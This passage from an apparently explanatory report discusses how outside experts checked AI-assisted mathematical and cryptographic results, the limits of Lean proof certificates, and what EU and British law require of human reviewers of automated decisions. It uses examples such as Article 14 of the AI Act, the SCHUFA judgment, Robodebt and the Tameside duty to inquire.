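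The panel was only partly independent of Anthropic, which decided who saw the results early and when to publish them. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the list of their affiliations does not mention funding or financial ties. CIRG also used unnamed AI models to optimise the attack and estimate its cost. If one of them was Claude, the panel relied partly on Anthropic's technology to judge Anthropic's result.

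Some members also had a stake in the systems under attack. Vadim Lyubashevsky helped design both standards, and in 2010 he, fellow member Chris Peikert and a third cryptographer introduced one of the structured-lattice problems. It would be hard to find a lattice expert without such ties. These ties do not seem to have made the panel defensive, since it predicted that the attack would improve and urged NIST to standardise schemes based on other mathematics.

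Publishing the papers was probably the best protection against bias, because any cryptographer could then contradict the panel. The next day, Ryan (2026) also concluded that the results did not break the standards, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* on the blog of the security firm Trail of Bits.

### What a Lean check leaves open

When Lean has checked a proof, the reviewer needs to check the statement instead of the proof. Lean's check shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the conclusion may not mean what its reader thinks. For this reason, *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) tells mathematicians to learn to read Lean.

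Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a simple example of a theorem stated incorrectly in the language. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. If someone wrote this in Lean using its "natural numbers", which include zero, the statement would be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove than the author intended would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

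Sometimes the formal proof covers only part of a paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but an official who heard that a result "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean had checked the result itself.

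Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The working proof is good evidence that the definitions are right, since wrong ones would probably have made the theorem false.

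The reviewer may need the developer's help to run the check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines of code, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anyone with similar hardware can repeat the test, but few outside reviewers have it. The check also depends on Lean being correct, and in 2026 Lean had a bug that affected the soundness of its checking.

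These problems mostly call for careful reading and don't justify ignoring certificates. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, an online collection of AI-formalised mathematics, warns that people still need to check that each formal statement matches the original. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a note by the computer scientist Richard DeMillo, makes the same point about Anthropic's lattice papers and links to a document on "departures" that Anthropic published with the code. DeMillo adds that a faster attack on very large lattices is not necessarily practical against the ones people use. Lean could confirm the proof even if no one had considered whether the attack was practical.

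### Understanding a result that everyone accepts

Some AI results are so easy to check that they barely need a certificate. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map that takes (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has an inverse that subtracts the square of the second number from the first. The determinant of the map's partial derivatives, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is 1 everywhere. The conjecture held that any polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse.

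By July 2026, someone had used Anthropic's model Fable to find a counterexample in three dimensions. A student with algebra software could check such a counterexample by confirming that the determinant is constant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Checking it therefore does not explain why this map works when so many others do not, which is the most interesting part. A mathematician who understood that might be able to construct more counterexamples, or see why the same trick fails in two dimensions. Tao was an intermediary for other mathematicians, who already had every reason to believe the result.

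The November 2026 proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture has a Lean certificate, and people have also read it. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured that if a low-degree polynomial in yes-or-no variables always takes values between 0 and 1, and is not nearly constant, then at least one variable has a substantial influence on it. The conjecture matters because when a quantum computer reads its input *T* times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer could read the most influential bit, work out the remaining polynomial, and repeat until little uncertainty is left, so for most inputs it would not need exponentially more reads than the quantum computer.

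The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Aaronson, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), reports that human experts have gone through and understood the proof. Their reading gives people a method they may be able to use elsewhere and a check on whether the formal statement is the intended one.

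This conjecture was well known, and one of the people it is named after writes a popular blog, so the result was likely to attract readers. Most of OpenAI's 722 papers will not get the same attention. An official who needs to know why a less famous result is true may find that nobody has read the paper closely enough to explain it.

### Testing whether authors understand their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to make authors do more of this work. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the conference's experimental rules, each paper needs a video in which an author explains it, and no author may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may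 use AI.

The video is a fairly weak test of whether someone can be a good intermediary for an AI-assisted result, because an author could rehearse an explanation that a language model had written. Many analysts in Anthropic's farming trial repeated the agent's arguments confidently, and they would probably have made convincing videos. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, especially if the examiner changed an assumption and asked which step of the proof would fail. According to Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), a group of theory faculty similarly wants hiring committees to test how well candidates understand their work, and to consider at most three works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones.

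The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for previous editions. If three reviewers spent ten hours each on every paper, reviewing would take about 50,000 hours, up from 24,000. The cap probably prevented a larger increase, but it limits only the most prolific authors, and AI also lets more people write a first paper. Reviewers could use AI to keep up, though their opinions would be less independent if they all used the same model.

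A shortage of expert reviewers would affect governments as well as conferences, because agencies would call on the same people when a new cryptographic attack appeared. Many younger mathematicians were already reconsidering academic careers. Training models to write proofs that are easier to follow might reduce reviewers' workload, though the early experiments used school mathematics.

### What to do about the lattice results

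Experts who agreed about what Anthropic had found gave different advice. CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It advised organisations to choose the highest security level each application can support, consider combining schemes based on different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace. Aaronson expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices, despite their larger keys. Ryan told organisations already using the new standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made in a rushed change was a greater danger than the attack.

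On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to the standards, starting with critical systems. This is mostly compatible with Ryan's advice, since NIST was addressing organisations that had yet to move and Ryan was reassuring those that already had. NIST published no technical reasoning, so it is unclear whether the panel's assessment influenced NIST.

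An organisation has to supply most of the facts for this decision itself. A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca is to worry if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how long the data must stay secret, *y* is how long it will take to change systems, and *z* is how long it will be before someone can break the present one. An attacker can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. A hospital that must protect records for 25 years, needs five years to change systems, and expects a capable quantum computer in 20 years is already ten years late. A shop whose payment messages lose their value within a day has much more time. The new proof is equally true for both. It bears only on *z*, and only for lattice systems, where it gives a reason to be less certain.

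### Findings that outsiders cannot check

In the same week, officials described other discoveries, and outsiders could not answer even the first question about them. On 2 December three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and declined to publish their methods.

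*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes experts trying to identify the affected systems from clues. One inferred from the National Security Agency's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on widely used elliptic curves. Another heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", a word cryptographers use more broadly than most people. Soghoian understands that those who know the details had to promise secrecy. NIST's statement of confidence appears to refer only to the published lattice work, so an official who took it as reassurance about the secret findings would have misunderstood it.

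Secrecy may be sensible while organisations replace the weak systems, but it prevents the public checking that made the lattice review trustworthy. A compromise may be possible when an attack on a signature scheme is practical to run. Outsiders could choose a message and ask the company to forge a signature on it. Anyone could then confirm that the forgery worked without learning the method, although they would learn which scheme was weak.

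Future panels may find it harder to see results. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the National Security Agency had stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and wanted any researchers who carried on to have security clearances and show the agency their results first. A panel that could see a result only after the agency had approved its members would be less independent of government, even if it were more independent of the companies.

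### Policy, medicine and intelligence

A claim that a foreign state controls several thousand accounts cannot have a certificate like the one for the lattice algorithm, because the claim does not follow from agreed assumptions and the evidence for it may be incomplete or false. The same is true of a diagnosis or a forecast of how a policy will work.

Software can still verify parts of such work, such as whether a treatment plan stays within a guideline's dose limits or whether an analyst's code produces the numbers in the report. But the gap between a formal statement and its intended meaning is much wider than in mathematics. A treatment plan can satisfy every written rule and still be wrong for a patient whose illness the guideline did not anticipate.

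Mathematicians also have advantages unrelated to Lean. They can publish a proof and let strangers look for mistakes, whereas a hospital cannot publish a patient's records and an intelligence agency will not publish its sources. Mathematicians can also wait, because a theorem stays true however long the review takes. Ryan expected cryptographers to need weeks or months to work out what the lattice results meant for the standards. A minister deciding whether to accuse a foreign state before an election may have only a few days.

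The lattice panel had the least support for its statements when it predicted that the attack would improve and when it relayed Anthropic's report of searches that had found nothing. In policy and intelligence, an analyst's whole brief may consist of such predictions and secondhand reports.

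## What the law requires of the human reviewer

A law on human review can require that a person take part in a decision or be able to change it. A signature is usually enough to prove participation, but participation is poor evidence of who holds real authority.

Suppose a welfare agency's AI system recommends whose benefits to stop. A specialist reviews each recommendation and reports to a manager, who decides. EU and British rules could cover this arrangement. Fewer of those rules cover an analyst who briefs a minister about a foreign campaign. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for national security, and the data protection rules on automated decisions apply to decisions about individuals.

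### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many that public authorities use to decide on benefits. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee them must be able to do the five things below. The other columns show who at the welfare agency could probably do each.

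| Ability | Specialist | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | Probably | Seldom |
| Stay aware of automation bias | With training | Only if told that AI was used |
| Interpret the output correctly | Probably | Sees only the report |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Only in the report | Yes |
| Interrupt the system safely | Perhaps | Perhaps |

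A person's presence alone does not meet these requirements, which concern what an overseer is able to do. But Article 14 does not say that any one overseer needs all five abilities, so the agency might assign oversight to the specialist and the manager together. Between them they could understand the system and override it, but the article has no rule on what one overseer must tell another. A wrong recommendation would still get through if the specialist's doubts never reached the manager.

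The EU AI Act requires a second human check only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check adds little if the second person just trusts the first. EU or national law can waive it for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are probably among the main users.

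Article 14 explicitly mentions automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no other EU law that names a cognitive bias. However, the developer only has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, and might do no more than include a warning in the instructions. In Skitka's flight experiments, telling students that they must verify the aid's directives did not help. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that awareness is not enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so developers should have to take measures that make automation bias less likely.

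Many causes of automation bias are outside the developer's control, because the agency decides the specialist's workload, deadlines and training. Article 26 requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the agency should share responsibility for making its staff aware of it.

Either duty would be hard to enforce. A single bad decision rarely proves that the specialist deferred to the machine, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might check time stamps for signs of inattention. They also warn that a developer could protect itself by designing a system that encourages too many objections. The specialist would then catch more errors but also reject more correct answers, which would harm the agency and its claimants.

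Some developers may avoid Article 14. A system in a listed field is not high-risk if its developer judges that it poses no significant risk, for example because it is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can give such a system influence that nobody intended.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that summer postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as welfare and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, exempts systems already in use unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The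 welfare agency could therefore install a system in 2027 and run it for almost three years without meeting Article 14.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

The 2025 briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is a useful guide to what "effective" might mean, though it is not a legal interpretation. The EDPS adopts four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024. An overseer needs a means of intervening, the information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that suit the role.

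Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm at Polish job centres sorted jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could officially override it but had little freedom to do so. They had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the incomes that welfare claimants reported with their tax records, and often issued a debt notice when the two differed. Employees were responsible for reviewing the notices and could in theory override them. But management put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy, so many employees processed them without proper review. A law that required only a reviewer with the power to override would have done little to prevent this.

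An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre also suggests that reviewers follow their employer's priorities. It involved 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

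The EDPS wants organisations to presume that a decision is automated when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Spanish police, for example, followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. As with the HART tool in Durham, frequent agreement does not prove that officers deferred to the tool, but the presumption would at least make the Spanish police examine how their officers reached their decisions.

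Airport security tests its screeners more directly. Software occasionally adds a fictional threat to an X-ray image and then shows the screener whether they caught it. The welfare agency could plant wrong recommendations in the same way. If the specialist caught two out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the correction rate *r* would be about 1% to 32%, which would be strong evidence of a weak check. If the agency withdrew the planted cases only after the manager had decided, it would also learn whether the specialist's warnings affected the manager's decisions.

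### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is older than the AI Act and works differently. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and laws with suitable safeguards. On a narrow reading, an organisation could avoid the rule by having a person make the final decision.

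The EU's Court of Justice took a broader view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

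The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court also said there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The customer could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision, and the bank generally could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

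The test is how far the score determines the outcome, which is close to asking who has real authority. A reviewer's presence and formal power to override are not enough, since a bank employee could presumably have approved the loan despite the score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

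The Court's reasoning probably extends to an expert standing between the score and the lender, though the Court did not consider that case. If the specialist at the welfare agency forwards the AI's recommendations and the manager normally follows them, the recommendations play much the same role as SCHUFA's scores. If the specialist endorses 95% of the recommendations to stop benefits and the manager accepts 98% of those, about 93% of the AI's recommendations to stop benefits become decisions, even though two people approved each one. If the specialist investigates every claim and the manager relies on the investigation, the agency has a much better argument that a person decided.

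When the AI is usually right, a court cannot distinguish these situations by the rate of agreement alone. It would need to know what the specialist did, such as what other evidence they consulted and whether they recorded an answer before seeing the AI's. The final report might not help, since few of the analysts in Anthropic's trial mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

The German court's finding covered only low scores. Banks might have carefully examined applicants with good scores while rejecting the others almost automatically. By the same reasoning, if the welfare agency rarely questioned recommendations to stop benefits, it could not defend itself by showing that it carefully reviewed recommendations to continue them.

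The judgment also makes it harder for a supplier to shift responsibility to the person who uses its output. The law firm Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* suggests that the ruling could affect suppliers in recruitment, healthcare and insurance, but only where the customer relies strongly on their output. But the right to an explanation belongs to the person affected, so an intermediary who needs to know how a score works may still have to negotiate with the supplier.

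The European Commission has since proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider reform. A March 2026 draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi.

### Britain's new rules and the duty to inquire

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA judgment. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British Article 22 with new provisions. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C has required safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists them as the rights to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

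Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, so a signature alone should not be enough to count as involvement. But the safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside them even if AI strongly influences the result. The welfare agency therefore has a reason to describe the specialist's review as meaningful, and claimants will find this hard to dispute because they cannot see the specialist at work.

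Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London Councils, points out that human review has two roles in data protection law. It helps to determine whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations must also provide it to comply. If the agency used the same specialist for both roles, a claimant who asked for human intervention might get the person who had already approved the recommendation.

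Huq argues that when AI advises and an official decides, the official has an older duty to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock set out this duty in a case about Tameside council. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the council to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. The council wanted to keep them, but teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and the education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him because he had not established whether the council could manage reasonably well without the teachers' help.

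Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, those steps should include checking whether the system is suitable and reliable, and that this inquiry should depend on how heavily the official relies on the system. The duty falls on the official rather than the reviewer. In principle, it would also cover a minister who receives an analyst's brief about a foreign campaign.

The duty to inquire is not very demanding. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court said that deciding what to find out is mainly up to the public body. A court will intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought that it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is sufficient for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because when an official relies substantially on a system, information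 about its reliability becomes central to a rational decision. Even on Huq's approach, however, a minister who asked whether a classifier was reliable, and was told that it was, might already have done enough.

What the intermediary passes on also matters. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava, the Court of Appeal held that a minister does not automatically know whatever officials know. If an analyst has doubts about a classifier but leaves them out of the brief, the minister has not taken them into account. British intelligence standards do not require an assessment to mention the methods behind it, so the minister may not know that a classifier was used.

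In 2020 the Court of Appeal refused to accept a human check as a substitute for investigating the system. It ruled against South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, partly because the force had not tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Officers reviewed possible matches before acting on them, but the court held that this did not satisfy the force's equality duty and noted that people also make mistakes in identification. The case did not rest on *Tameside*, but the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* gives councils similar advice under the duty to inquire. A council that cannot explain where an important input came from, or how good it is, may struggle to defend its decision.

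### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required meaningful human input. Green argued that all three approaches depend on people overseeing algorithms, which research suggests they cannot do reliably. The policies can then legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism by promising that a person will catch the mistakes.

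The reviewer may also take the blame. The EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such people "moral crumple zones" because they shield the technology from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields the driver in a crash.

Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm was appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight would work. The public could then review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

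Defenders of oversight rules accept much of this criticism. The EDPS agrees that human review cannot excuse a defective system, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its suppliers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many lacked the time or understanding to challenge Watson. The EDPS still thinks oversight can be a useful safeguard alongside others if organisations create the right conditions. It describes a scheme by Laux that assumes overseers may be biased or incompetent. Overseers would serve limited terms and share decisions, organisations would publish tests of how well the oversight worked, and people could challenge the oversight in court. Organisations would also have to justify using the AI system, so the scheme has much in common with Green's proposal.

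Laux and Ruschemeier suggest, as another possible defence, that legislators may prefer to tolerate some human error rather than let decision-making power shift to machines. This is a good reason to keep people involved when the choice is partly political, such as whether to count every farm equally. It is less persuasive to a claimant who loses benefits because a tired specialist overruled a correct recommendation. It also assumes that the human reviewer really has power over the decision, which Green doubts.

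The trials with clinicians do not fully support either side, since reviewers caught some of the AI's errors but sometimes introduced more errors than they corrected. Green's demand for evidence about each arrangement therefore seems better founded than a general rule for or against human review. Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to measure how many wrong recommendations a reviewer catches. Laux and Ruschemeier come close to reading such a requirement into it, arguing that effective oversight means little unless someone assesses whether the measures against automation bias have worked.
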